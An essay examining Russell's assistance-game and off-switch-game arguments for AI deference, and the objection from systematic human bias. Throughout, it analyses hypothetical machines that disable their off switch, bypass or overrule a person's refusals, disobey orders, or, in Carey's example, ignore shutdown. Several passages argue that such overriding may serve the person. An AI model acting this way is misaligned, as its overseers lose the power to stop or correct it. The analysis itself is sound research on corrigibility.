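# How defenders of provably beneficial AI answer the objection from systematic human bias

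## Why uncertainty about preferences is supposed to make a machine defer

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the term "provably beneficial AI" for machines that can be proved, under stated assumptions, to benefit people. He proposes machines that do not know exactly what people want and that learn it from how people behave. He argues that such a machine has a reason to ask permission, accept correction and let people switch it off. One objection is that many human errors lean in a predictable direction, so a machine that learns from people's behaviour may learn the wrong thing, or may conclude, perhaps correctly, that it should overrule them. How much this objection weakens his argument depends on a specific assumption he makes about people.

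### Fixed objectives and the off switch

Most AI research has followed what Russell calls the standard model, in which people define an objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that this suits artificial settings such as a Go board but breaks down in the wider world, where people are unlikely to state what they want completely and correctly. In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, he gives the podcast host Sean Carroll the example of a machine told to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. The machine could do this by getting rid of the human race. If its owners added a rule against killing, it could instead spend decades persuading people not to have children, and a rule against that would leave some other loophole.

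An off switch may not be enough to control a capable machine with a fixed objective. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The machine can't achieve its objective once it is off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from reaching the switch, even if it has no instinct for self-preservation.

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019) Russell offered three principles to replace the standard model:

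1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realize human preferences as far as it can.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes, in the end, from what people do.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean a person's ranking of whole futures, of all the ways the world might go. A machine on this plan has no fixed goal to protect from interference. In the carbon dioxide case, if it does not know whether people would rather be alive or dead, the rational course is to ask before acting, and a refusal gives it new evidence. Russell stressed to Carroll that the machine needs no special rule to make it ask or accept shutdown. Both behaviors are supposed to follow from its objective and its uncertainty together.

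### Assistance games

The mathematics is older than the book. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, defined a game between a human and a robot, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The four were all at Berkeley, and they are the main proponents of the argument. CIRL belongs to a broader class now called assistance games.

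The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and probabilities for how the world moves from one state to the next. It also has a reward function, which represents what the human wants as a number and depends on a parameter θ. Chance fixes θ at the start, and only the human sees it, though both players know the prior probability of each value. At every step both players act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward, the human's. The machine therefore has to infer θ from what the human does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it need not store the whole history to do well, because some best pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the machine's current beliefs about θ.

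Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers a reward function from behaviour, but it assumes the person acts alone and does the task as well as possible. In an assistance game, the person may do better by teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52 and she were acting alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that took this for an expert's ordinary behaviour would learn only that θ is at least one half. If it initially considered all values of θ equally likely, it would then make ninety paperclips, worth 46.8 to her, when fifty of each would have been worth 50. By making one of each item, she gives up 0.04 but can signal that she is close to indifferent,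 provided that the robot interprets her choice as a signal rather than a small mistake.

Hadfield-Menell told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on existential risk from AI, that such games are primarily an analytical tool, and that merely designing a present-day system as the solution to one would not meaningfully reduce that risk. The inference methods available when he spoke could not track the kinds of uncertainty that a very capable machine would need to.

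### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a further paper by the same four researchers, reduces the assistance game to one decision. The machine is considering a single action, whose utility to the human is U. The human knows U when she has to decide, although she could not have written out her whole utility function in advance. The machine has only a probability distribution over U. It moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and abiding by her answer. Whatever happens, both players receive the human's utility.

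| Machine's move | Human says no | Human says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | U |

"Act at once" stands for every way of bypassing the human, including disabling the off switch. Hadfield-Menell explained to Filan that the model includes this option because it was meant to study the incentive to accept oversight, and for that the machine must be able to act without any. The table also shows that proposing an action to the human takes no time and costs no money.

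The quantity of interest is the deference incentive, Δ. It is the expected utility of deferring minus that of the machine's best alternative:

Δ = E[utility of deferring] − max{E[U], 0}

A positive Δ means that the machine does better, by its own objective, if it leaves the decision to the human.

### Rob, Alice and the hotel

In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of Rob, a machine that works as Alice's personal assistant and must decide whether to book her into an expensive hotel. The philosopher Sven Neth sets out the numbers in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), a critical study of the result. Rob does not know how much Alice would like the hotel, and treats every utility between −40 and 60 as equally likely. Booking outright therefore has an expected utility of 10, while doing nothing has a utility of 0. If those are the only two options, Rob should book.

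Suppose Rob instead proposes the booking and waits. A rational Alice approves if the hotel is worth zero or more to her and refuses otherwise. There is a 60 per cent chance that she approves, and in those cases the hotel is worth 30 to her on average. In the other 40 per cent she refuses and gets 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, compared with 10 for booking outright, so Δ is 8.

The gain comes entirely from the bookings that Alice stops, since Rob would have made the others anyway. Four times in ten she would dislike the hotel, and booking it outright would then leave her worse off by 20 on average, so letting her stop those bookings gains 0.4 × 20 = 8.

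Rob need not be in much doubt for this to work. Neth also takes the case in which the range runs from −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking outright is now worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Deferring is still better, but by half a point instead of eight, so even a modest flaw in Alice's judgement could eliminate the advantage.

### Why the veto is worth having

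Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generalizes the example. Suppose the human is rational in the sense just used: she allows the action exactly when U is zero or more. Then:

- deferring is never worse than the best alternative (Δ ≥ 0);
- deferring is strictly better (Δ > 0) if the machine gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative.

The proof assumes a rational human, so deferring yields U when U is positive and zero otherwise. Compared with acting at once, deferring avoids all the losses, so its advantage is the probability of a loss times the average size of a loss. Compared with switching off, it secures all the gains, so its advantage is the probability of a gain times the average size of a gain. Δ is the smaller of these two advantages, and neither can be negative. For the first hotel, they are 8 and 18.

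The argument does not depend on the flat distribution in the hotel case. When the machine's beliefs form a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that Δ grows as the curve widens and shrinks as its mean moves away from zero in either direction. A machine therefore gains most from asking when it is very unsure and its best guess is that acting would do about as much good as harm.

The veto is valuable because it depends on U. Suppose Alice still approved 60 per cent of proposals, but at random, regardless of what she thought of the hotel. Deferring would then be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 from booking outright. In general, a yes or no that is independent of U can never make deferring better than the best alternative, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning striking the machine. A rational human, by contrast, refuses only when the action would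 have been bad for her, so a machine that aims to benefit her loses nothing by obeying.

"The Off-Switch Game" compares this to a well-known result about the value of information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never leaves a decision-maker foreseeably worse off, provided that the decision-maker maximizes expected utility and is certain to revise its probabilities by the standard rule. Neth points out that the comparison is imperfect, because someone who merely learns Alice's answer can still act against it, while a machine that defers, in the game's sense, has given up that option. If Alice is rational, the difference has no practical effect, because none of her refusals is worth ignoring. If her refusals may be wrong, obeying her can be worse than learning her answer and then deciding, and Good's theorem supports only learning her answer.

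The model also assumes that the game lasts one round and that the human's answer is the machine's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if the machine had other sources, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide whether to act.

### What deference rests on

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude in their Remark 1 that a cooperative machine's incentive to defer stems from its uncertainty about the person's preferences, together with the assumption that the person is "effective at choosing actions in accordance with those preferences". The incentive can disappear if the machine is certain about the preferences or if the assumption fails.

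If Rob were certain that the hotel was worth exactly 10 to Alice, deferring to a rational Alice would also be worth 10, and he would have no reason to prefer deferring to booking, or booking to deferring. If she mistakenly refused one time in twenty, deferring would be worth 9.5, and Rob should book without asking. "The Off-Switch Game" proves as a corollary that when a machine is certain of the human's preferences, deferring is optimal only if the human is rational.

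This matters because a machine becomes less uncertain as it learns. Carroll asked Russell whether such systems would grow old and crotchety. Russell replied that in a sense they would, but that he did not expect them to become certain in practice. He said that no book on human needs records what colour people would like the sky to be, and that people are often ignorant of their own preferences, as he was about durian, a pungent fruit he had never tried. He added that a machine which revises its beliefs correctly becomes certain only of the truth, provided its initial beliefs allow for every preference structure a human could have. He called that condition "a tall order". If it holds, a machine that stops asking does so because it already knows the answer.

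Designers also cannot simply keep the machine in doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a version of the game in which the machine receives a noisy signal of what the customer wants. They found that making the machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but lowers the value it produces. The loss is steeper when the machine has more actions to choose from. They conclude that overconfident machines will be hard to correct and underconfident ones will be ineffective.

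The objection from systematic bias attacks the other support, the assumption of an effective human. The assumption's proponents never claimed that real people satisfy it. The off-switch paper also considers a human who errs at random, mostly when little is at stake. Russell has since written that the basic assistance game can be extended to allow for imperfectly rational humans. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018), which he co-wrote, gives a faster method of solving these games that also relaxes the assumption of rationality. Russell told Carroll that the gap between the idealized human, with stable and consistent preferences, and actual people was probably the hardest conceptual part of his programme.

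The proponents' framework allows for human error, but each elaboration of it needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's preferences and errors together produce her behaviour. Theorem 1 uses the simplest such model, in which Alice knows what the hotel is worth to her and never gives the wrong answer.

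## Random error and systematic bias in the off-switch game

Real people give wrong answers, and a machine should sometimes allow for that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. They think the car should not offer the child a prominent button for stopping it. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and a toddler could hardly understand a fault in its driving or respond to it properly. To weigh a machine's uncertainty against a human's poor judgement, the researchers chose a model in which human errors are random.

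### Noise and bias

In this model, called noisy rationality, the human lets the action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here U is again the action's utility to Alice, and β is the amount of noise. If β is close to zero she is rational, and as β grows her answer approaches a coin toss. She is less likely to make a mistake the more utility she would lose by it. With β at 10, she would wrongly refuse a hotel worth 10 to her about 27 per cent of the time, one worth 30 about 5 per cent of the time, and one worth 50 less than 1 per cent of the time.

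The model is appealing partly because a single number covers every degree of reliability, from random to perfect choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also mentions two theoretical justifications. One is that noisy rationality assumes as little as possible beyond certain constraints taken from observed behaviour (it has maximum entropy). The other derives it from limited mental resources, by supposing that people must spend energy to find out which option is best. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that noise cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally.

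Some errors consistently go in one direction. *Limited or Biased* (2022), which models human investors in financial markets, distinguishes these from random mistakes. Three such biases could affect Alice. Present bias leads her to give too much weight to what happens now. She pays for the hotel tonight but benefits from a good night's sleep tomorrow, so she turns down rooms that she will wish she had taken. Framing effects make her answer depend on how Rob words the proposal. She accepts a room described as "an extra hour's sleep" but refuses the same room described as "twice the price of the motel". Overconfidence leads her to believe that she can give a good talk after four hours' sleep beside a motorway.

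Random errors average out. If Rob could propose the same hotel to a noisy Alice a hundred times, and he knew how noisy she was, he could estimate roughly what the hotel was worth to her from the share of proposals she approved. A strongly present-biased Alice might refuse it all hundred times, and Rob would be no closer to knowing its value to her.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate the difference with a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but for four days she takes route A. Noisy rationality treats each morning's choice as a fresh draw, so if the machine already knows that she wants to get to work quickly, it still predicts route B with high confidence on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan, the second of whom also worked on the off-switch paper, report that in some environments this model predicted human behaviour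 no better than a random baseline did. (They use β for the degree of rationality, so a high β in their formula means little noise.)

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes experiments with simulated people who had particular biases. The researchers inferred what these people wanted using either a fixed noise level, a noise level fitted to the person, or the true model of the bias. Fitting the noise level helped, but it could not always capture biased behaviour accurately.

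Biases can nonetheless be described as precisely as noise. *Human irrationality* (2021) starts from a person who plans perfectly and changes one part of the calculation at a time. If she discounts the future too heavily, she becomes short-sighted. If she is wrong about how her actions change the world, she may be too optimistic or suffer from an illusion of control. If she values losses and gains on different scales, she becomes averse to losses. A designer who knew which of these biases applied to Alice could include them in the machine's model of her.

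If Alice is rational, her chance of approving the hotel jumps from zero to one as its value to her rises past zero. Random error makes this change gradual, but for every value of β she is still equally likely to approve or refuse a hotel that is worth nothing to her. Systematic bias can shift that even-odds point to a higher value, so that she refuses most hotels that are moderately good for her.

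### What Theorem 2 adds

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives the deference incentive for a human who may be wrong, on the assumption that the machine's beliefs about U form a bell curve:

Δ = σ²E[π̇] − |μ|Pr(C)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- μ is the mean of the machine's beliefs, its best guess at what the action is worth to her. The bars in |μ| mean that only its size counts.
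- σ² is the variance of those beliefs, which measures how uncertain the machine is.
- π̇ is the slope of the human's approval curve, or how fast her chance of approving rises as the action gets better for her. E[π̇] is the average slope, weighted by how likely the machine considers each value of U.
- C is a correction, in which she overrides the machine's best guess. If μ is positive, that means refusing the action, and if μ is negative, it means approving it. Pr(C) is the probability of a correction.

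The proof starts with the expected utility of deferring, which is E[Uπ(U)] because deferring yields U whenever she approves. If U follows a bell curve, a standard identity splits this into μE[π] + σ²E[π̇]. If μ is positive, the machine's best alternative is to act at once, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ²E[π̇] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that she refuses. If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth nothing, and the same formula results.

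The second term, |μ|Pr(C), is the machine's expected loss if her corrections were unrelated to U, like the lightning in the earlier comparison. The first term is the expected gain from her corrections because they do depend on U, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty. Deferring is best when the gain exceeds the loss. If the average slope is negative, so that on the whole she is more likely to approve actions that are worse for her, deferring is never the best choice.

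For a noisily rational human, the average slope equals E[π(1 − π)]/β. It is small if her choices are very noisy or if the machine can nearly always predict her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ, the machine's incentive to defer, for many combinations of noise and uncertainty. The incentive is strong when the machine is uncertain and the human is nearly rational, and there is none when the machine is confident and the human is very noisy, as in the toddler's case. If the machine's best guess of the action's value is exactly zero, deferring is optimal at every noise level.

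The derivation does not require the errors to be random. The theorem holds for any approval curve with a well-defined slope, and a sudden jump can be treated as a very steep slope. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues interpret the theorem only for noise, which they describe as a very simple kind of suboptimality. They left the effects of a wrong model of the human to future work.

### Where the errors fall

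How often Alice can be wrong before Rob should stop deferring to her depends heavily on which answers she gets wrong. In the first hotel example, where utilities run from −40 to 60, deferring to a rational Alice was worth 18 and booking outright was worth 10. Wrong answers reduce the 18, so Rob should keep deferring as long as the share of wrong answers, multiplied by the average loss from a wrong answer, is less than 8.

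| Alice's errors | Average cost of an error | Largest share of wrong answers at which Rob should still defer |
|---|---|---|
| She reverses her answer at random, whatever the hotel | 26 | about 31% |
| She is noisily rational | 22 | about 36% |
| She refuses mildly good hotels, worth 0 to 40 | 20 | 40% |
| She refuses the very best hotels | 52 | about 15% |

If Alice turns down every hotel worth between 0 and 40, she is wrong about two proposals in five, and deferring to her is still as good as booking. If her mistakes are to turn down only the best hotels, she can be wrong about no more than one in seven before deferring becomes worse than booking, because each mistake loses more value. A low error rate therefore does not by itself show that a person is safe to defer to.

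Noisy rationality is a generous assumption about people. With β at 10, Alice answers wrongly in about 14 per cent of cases, but most of these errors concern hotels that make little difference to her, so the value of deferring falls only from 18 to about 16.5. If she instead refused the best 15 per cent of hotels, she would be wrong about as often, but her errors would remove nearly all the advantage of deferring.

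The direction of the error matters too. Suppose Alice approved everything, including the 40 per cent of hotels that she would dislike. Deferring would then be worth 10, the same as booking outright, because Rob would have booked those hotels anyway. As long as his best guess favours booking, only wrong refusals can make asking worse than acting.

The error rate Rob can tolerate also depends on his uncertainty. In the second hotel example, where he is already 90 per cent sure that Alice would like the hotel, Neth calculates that misleading answers in about 1.2 per cent of cases are enough to stop him deferring to her.

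### More general models of a fallible human

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that bell-curve beliefs and noisy rationality are often unnatural assumptions, so they allow the machine any beliefs about U and let the human's chance of error depend on U. They represent an irrational human as a rational player who, with some probability, maximizes her own utility and otherwise minimizes it. Because she has only two possible answers, minimizing her utility means giving the wrong one.

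Their main theorem reduces the machine's decision to five numbers. These are the probability p that the action is good for her, its average benefit g if it is good, its average harm h if it is bad, and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that she answers correctly in each case. Deferring is then worth

p × r₊ × g − (1 − p) × (1 − r₋) × h

The first part is what she gains from good actions that she approves, and the second is what she loses from bad ones that she fails to stop. (The printed theorem has r₋ where 1 − r₋ belongs, but the proof has the correct term.)

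Separating r₊ from r₋ improves the study of bias, because the formula can then represent a person who is too ready to refuse. But the five numbers include only how often she is wrong about good actions, not whether those actions are slightly good or excellent. Suppose Alice refuses every hotel worth more than 40, which is a third of the hotels that would be good for her. By the formula, deferring is worth 0.6 × ⅔ × 30 = 12, so Rob should ask her. In fact, her refusals lower the value of deferring by 10, to 8, so Rob should book. The result holds only if, among good actions and among bad ones, her mistakes are unrelated to the size of the stakes, although Wängberg and colleagues present it as complete for arbitrary kinds of irrationality. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) keep the same description of the human when they extend the game to two machines in *On Corrigibility and Alignment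 in Multi Agent Games*.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find it counterintuitive to treat an irrational human as someone who minimizes her own utility. They also point out that the machine in that version of the game never learns her preferences. In their version, the human first sends the machine a set of her choices between pairs of options. The machine uses these to estimate her utility function and how uncertain that estimate is, before deciding whether to act, do nothing or defer. When she compares options, random noise is added to the value of each, so she may confuse two that are close in value but will rarely confuse two that are far apart.

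They prove a result for each combination of human and machine:

| | Machine certain of her utility | Machine uncertain of her utility |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring is never worse than the alternatives | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human with noisy judgement | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal only if its expected utility is at least that of the best alternative |

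If the human is fallible, the machine's uncertainty is necessary for deference but does not guarantee it. Benavoli and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a second model of error, in which the human cannot tell two options apart if their values differ by less than a fixed amount. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine learned from 30 noisy choices. A machine that kept only its best estimate of the human's utility never deferred, while machines that also estimated their uncertainty sometimes did. They take this as a reason not to build AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

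These proofs strengthen the off-switch result but do not extend it to biased humans. In the noise model, errors are equally likely in either direction, and both players know how large the noise is. In both models, Alice's mistakes concern options of similar value, so neither model covers an Alice who confidently refuses excellent hotels.

In a later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the same three researchers acknowledge that their two error models describe one type of limitation, an inability to distinguish close options, and add that some apparent errors may have another source. Suppose Alice cares about both comfort and thrift and has no settled way of trading one against the other. If she has to say yes or no, she may accept a hotel on Monday and refuse the same hotel on Tuesday. A machine that assumes she has a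 single utility function will treat the reversal as a mistake, even though she has no single ranking to get wrong.

### An Alice who refuses too much

Suppose a strong bias leads Alice to approve a hotel only if it is worth more than 50 to her. Present bias could have this effect if she gives far too much weight to the price she pays tonight. Rob has the same beliefs as in the first hotel example. Alice now approves one proposal in ten, and these hotels are worth 55 to her on average, so deferring is worth 0.1 × 55 = 5.5.

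If Rob knows about the threshold, he should book without asking, since booking is worth 10. The hotels Alice refuses now range from −40 to 50 and are worth 5 to her on average, so on balance her veto makes her worse off. Even if Rob could hear her answer and still decide for himself, it wouldn't help him, because he would book whether she said yes or no.

If Rob believes that Alice is rational, he defers to her expecting a value of 18 but gets 5.5. When she refuses a hotel, he concludes that, on average, it would have left her worse off by 20, but it would have left her better off by 5. He expects her to approve six proposals in ten, but she approves one. If he kept a record of her answers and continued to trust them, he would conclude that she dislikes nearly all expensive hotels, and he would leave her in the motel on a night when he could not reach her.

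Theorem 2 shows that this result does not depend on the flat distribution. Suppose Rob's beliefs form a bell curve with the same mean (μ = 10) and spread (σ ≈ 29). For a rational Alice, the credit for responsive corrections is 10.8 and the lightning term is 3.6, so Δ is 7.2. For an Alice whose threshold is 50, the credit falls to 4.4 and the lightning term rises to 9.2, so Δ is −4.8. The average slope of her approval curve is still positive, and every hotel she approves is better for her than every hotel she refuses, but her threshold is too high. If Rob's best guess had been zero, the lightning term would have been zero too, and he would have gained by deferring even to her, because the few hotels she approves are very good.

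Rob should still defer to Alice if her bias is milder. If she approves any hotel worth more than 20, she wrongly refuses one proposal in five, but deferring is worth 16, so Rob should ask her even if he knows about the bias. With these beliefs, he should stop asking only when her threshold passes 40. In the second hotel example, where his beliefs run from −10 to 90, he should stop once it passes 10. A bias that is too small to justify bypassing the human while a machine is very unsure can therefore justify it once the machine has learned more about her.

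### The objection, premise by premise

The two versions of Rob are the two halves of the objection from systematic bias, which runs as follows:

1. A machine built on Russell's principles defers only if it expects deferring to serve the person's preferences at least as well as anything else it could do.
2. It can correctly expect this only if the person's answers follow her preferences closely enough, given how uncertain the machine is.
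3. On some important choices, people's systematic biases are strong enough that following their answers would serve them worse than following the machine's best guess.
4. On any such choice, the machine's human model either includes the bias or leaves it out.
5. If the model includes the bias, the machine has a reason to bypass the person, as Rob does when he books for 10 instead of deferring for 5.5. Deference is lost.
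6. If the model leaves the bias out, the machine may defer, but the person gets less than she could have had and the machine draws false conclusions about what she wants. Benefit is lost.

It follows that on these choices, uncertainty about preferences does not secure both deference and benefit.

The proponents can hardly reject the first two premises, since both follow from the definition of Δ and the second is close to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own Remark 1. The argument is also consistent with both theorems, because it concerns people who do not satisfy Theorem 1's assumption and for whom Theorem 2 can give a negative Δ.

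The third premise is about actual people, so the hotel example cannot establish it. Alice, who turns down five out of every six hotels that would be good for her, is an extreme case, and none of the papers on the off-switch game measures how large real biases are compared with a real machine's uncertainty. But a less extreme bias can threaten deference if the machine is already fairly confident. The sixth premise requires even less bias, because a machine with a false human model can misread a person whose bias is too mild to threaten deference. Small misreadings may do little harm, depending on what else the machine uses its conclusions for.

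The fourth premise is the easiest to question. A machine may be unsure whether Alice is biased and divide its belief among several models of human behavior, so it need not fully accept or ignore her bias.

### What would count as an answer

The original argument relied on near-rationality, the assumption that people's answers follow their preferences closely enough to make deferring worthwhile. A defender who gives up that assumption has to put something else in its place. The reply answers the objection if it restores deference or benefit from assumptions that meet two conditions:

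- they are more plausible than near-rationality;
- someone could check them without already knowing the person's true preferences.

If the new assumptions fail either condition, the reply has moved the problem to another place.

The second condition excludes some attractive solutions. Suppose Rob's designer tells him that Alice's threshold is 50 when it should be zero. Rob can then interpret her answers correctly. But to discover the error in her threshold, the designer had to compare Alice's refusals with what the hotels were worth to her, which is what Rob was supposed to find out. Near-rationality has the same weakness, since nobody can confirm that a person's choices follow her preferences without knowing something about those preferences independently.

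A reply may also restore either the benefit to the human or her power to stop the robot, but give up the other. If Rob overrules Alice and books a hotel she is later glad of, he has benefited her, but she has lost the power to stop him, which the off-switch game was meant to protect.

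## Whether a machine should overrule a biased person

The most direct reply to the objection is that a machine which knows about a person's bias may indeed bypass her, but that this isn't a fault. If Alice's refusals make her worse off on average, a machine that serves her preferences shouldn't obey them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this view of the toddler in the driverless car, and argue more generally that if a machine knows what a person wants and expects her to choose badly, "it should take steps to prevent that suboptimality".

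### The toddler and the other adults

Their case depends on the child's limited capacity to reason. They note that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, who may depend on the car just as much but can judge whether it is driving badly.

Few people would want the toddler to have the switch, but her situation differs from Alice's. Her parents put her in the car, and presumably they or the manufacturer can still stop it, so a car that ignores her remains under some adult's control. Alice is the only human in the off-switch game, and if Rob bypasses her, nobody can stop him. The adults also know that toddlers are poor judges of driving without having to ask the car. Rob has to infer Alice's bias or take his designer's word for it. (Bias is also not the only reason to bypass someone: Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch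 Game*, show that a machine may do better by not deferring even to a perfectly rational person, if she lacks information that it has.)

### Obedience against value

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, 2017) turned the reply into a theorem. In its model, a human gives a robot an order at every step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. Each possible action has a list of features, such as a hotel's price and how quiet it is. The action's reward is a weighted sum of those features, and only the human knows the weights, θ. Most of the paper assumes that each step is independent of the last, so the robot's actions have no later consequences, though it can still learn from past orders.

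"Should Robots be Obedient?" compares a blindly obedient robot with one that estimates the person's preferences, θ, from all the orders so far and then does whatever is best by that estimate. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows an order. The autonomy advantage is the robot's expected extra reward compared with following the order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so it can gain one only by sometimes disobeying.

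Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot acts on its average estimate of θ and never does worse in expectation than the obedient robot. It obeys every order only if the human is rational. Otherwise it can use earlier orders to recognize a mistake. If Alice has chosen the quiet hotel twenty times and then orders a noisy one that is no better in any other way, the robot books the quiet one. As orders accumulate, its estimate approaches the true weights, and it eventually follows only the orders that are best for her. The more erratic she is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the longer it takes to reach that gain, because her orders are poorer evidence.

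A designer who insists on obedience gives up some value. But the guarantee that the best robot does at least as well as the obedient one is nearly true by definition, since the best robot could copy the obedient one. The guarantee also depends on the robot's prior and its human model being correct. In the experiments, the humans err only at random. Suppose Alice gives price twice the weight it really has for her in every order. A robot that expected only random errors would settle on the doubled weight, so it would correct her occasional slips but preserve her bias.

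### When the machine is mistaken

Milli and colleagues think a robot's model of human preferences and behaviour will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, and they warn that the autonomy advantage can then become a "rebellion regret". They tested several kinds of model error.

A robot that uses maximum likelihood picks the weights θ under which the human's orders would have been most probable. A wrong estimate of her noise β does it no harm, because her orders depend only on the ratio of θ to β. The error scales all the weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The theoretically optimal robot is more vulnerable to this error because it balances her orders against a prior, and β determines how much each order counts.

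Missing features are a more serious problem. If Alice chooses hotels with step-free access and the robot's list of features doesn't include it, her orders look like mistakes. In simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have and sometimes earned less than a blindly obedient robot would. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still reached the maximum advantage eventually. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

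They also propose a way for the robot to check whether its list of features is complete. A maximum-likelihood robot will follow the first order it receives as long as some weighting of the features on its list would make that order the best one. The robot can therefore obey for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation) and count how many of those orders it would have followed if each had been the first. If the share is noticeably below one, the list is probably incomplete and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulation, this robot did better than an unchecked one when features were missing and equally well when none were.

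The check misses some systematic biases. If Alice doubles the weight on price, some set of weights still explains her orders perfectly, so the robot passes the check and acts on the wrong weights. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not truly noisily rational. They advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience.

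In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that a machine may have errors that no check of this kind would find. He wants machines to be corrigible, which includes shutting down when told to and doing nothing to prevent the instruction. In his example, a machine chooses between a safe action and a risky one whose value depends on θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The true value of the risky action is 2 − 52θ, but in one case in ten a programmer's sign error makes the machine calculate 2 + 52θ instead.

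| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty machine calculates it | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |

The faulty machine chooses the risky action whatever probabilities it assigns to the values of θ, so no order from the human can change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases the sign error coincides with θ = 1 and the human loses 50, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. Since no play of the game can gain her more than 2, she loses on average however she plays.

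Carey then adds a shutdown option, worth 0, which the human can order once the machine has started on the risky action. This improves the outcome only if the programmers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order, because otherwise the faulty machine expects at least 2 from carrying on and ignores her. With obedience hard-coded, she can order the safe action every time, and order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one instead. She gets 1 from a sound machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

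Carey chose the numbers to make the point, and they do not show how common such faults would be. If the sign error occurred in fewer than about 6 per cent of cases, the human could benefit overall even without the hard-coded shutdown. The example shows, however, that uncertainty about θ does not protect against an error in the formula that contains θ. The faulty machine has exactly the right probabilities for θ, but by its calculation shutting down can never be best. Its model of humans allows for occasional mistakes, so it can interpret the shutdown order only as a mistake. The car ignores the toddler for the same reason, and nothing in the machine's own reasoning distinguishes the two cases.

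Hard-coding has limits too. Carey shows that the faulty version of the machine will avoid the shutdown option if it can reach its goal by a route on which that option never comes up. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound machine switch itself off at once. A reward that exactly offsets the machine's loss from shutting down works if avoiding the button leaves the machine worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings a slight gain.

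Carey also constructs a case that defeats the check proposed by Milli and colleagues. In this case, a machine represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the human's orders perfectly during the trial period, passes the check, and then performs the bad action indefinitely. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers can verify and that works even if the prior and the reward function contain serious mistakes. He considers it feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework, but he does not build one.

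### A small chance of a misleading answer

Carey's machine contains a programming error. In the main example of Neth, nothing is wrong with Rob at all. Take the second hotel again, with utilities from −10 to 90, where booking outright is worth 40. Suppose that, with probability ε, Alice's answer is the opposite of what she really prefers. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

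The first part comes from good hotels that Alice correctly approves and the second from bad ones that she wrongly approves. The total falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent, which gives Neth's threshold. Nearly all the loss comes from wrong refusals, so a bias that only made her refuse good hotels, at the same rate and regardless of how good they were, would have almost the same effect.

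An answer may mislead Rob because he mishears a yes as a no, which better microphones might fix. Alice may also be lying, deceiving herself about what she wants, or answering strategically, which is harder to fix. A designer could try to make Rob assume that people never mislead him. Neth doubts this would be feasible with every training method. He also points out that such a machine would do badly at tasks that require an accurate picture of human psychology, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy, so few people would deploy it for anything important.

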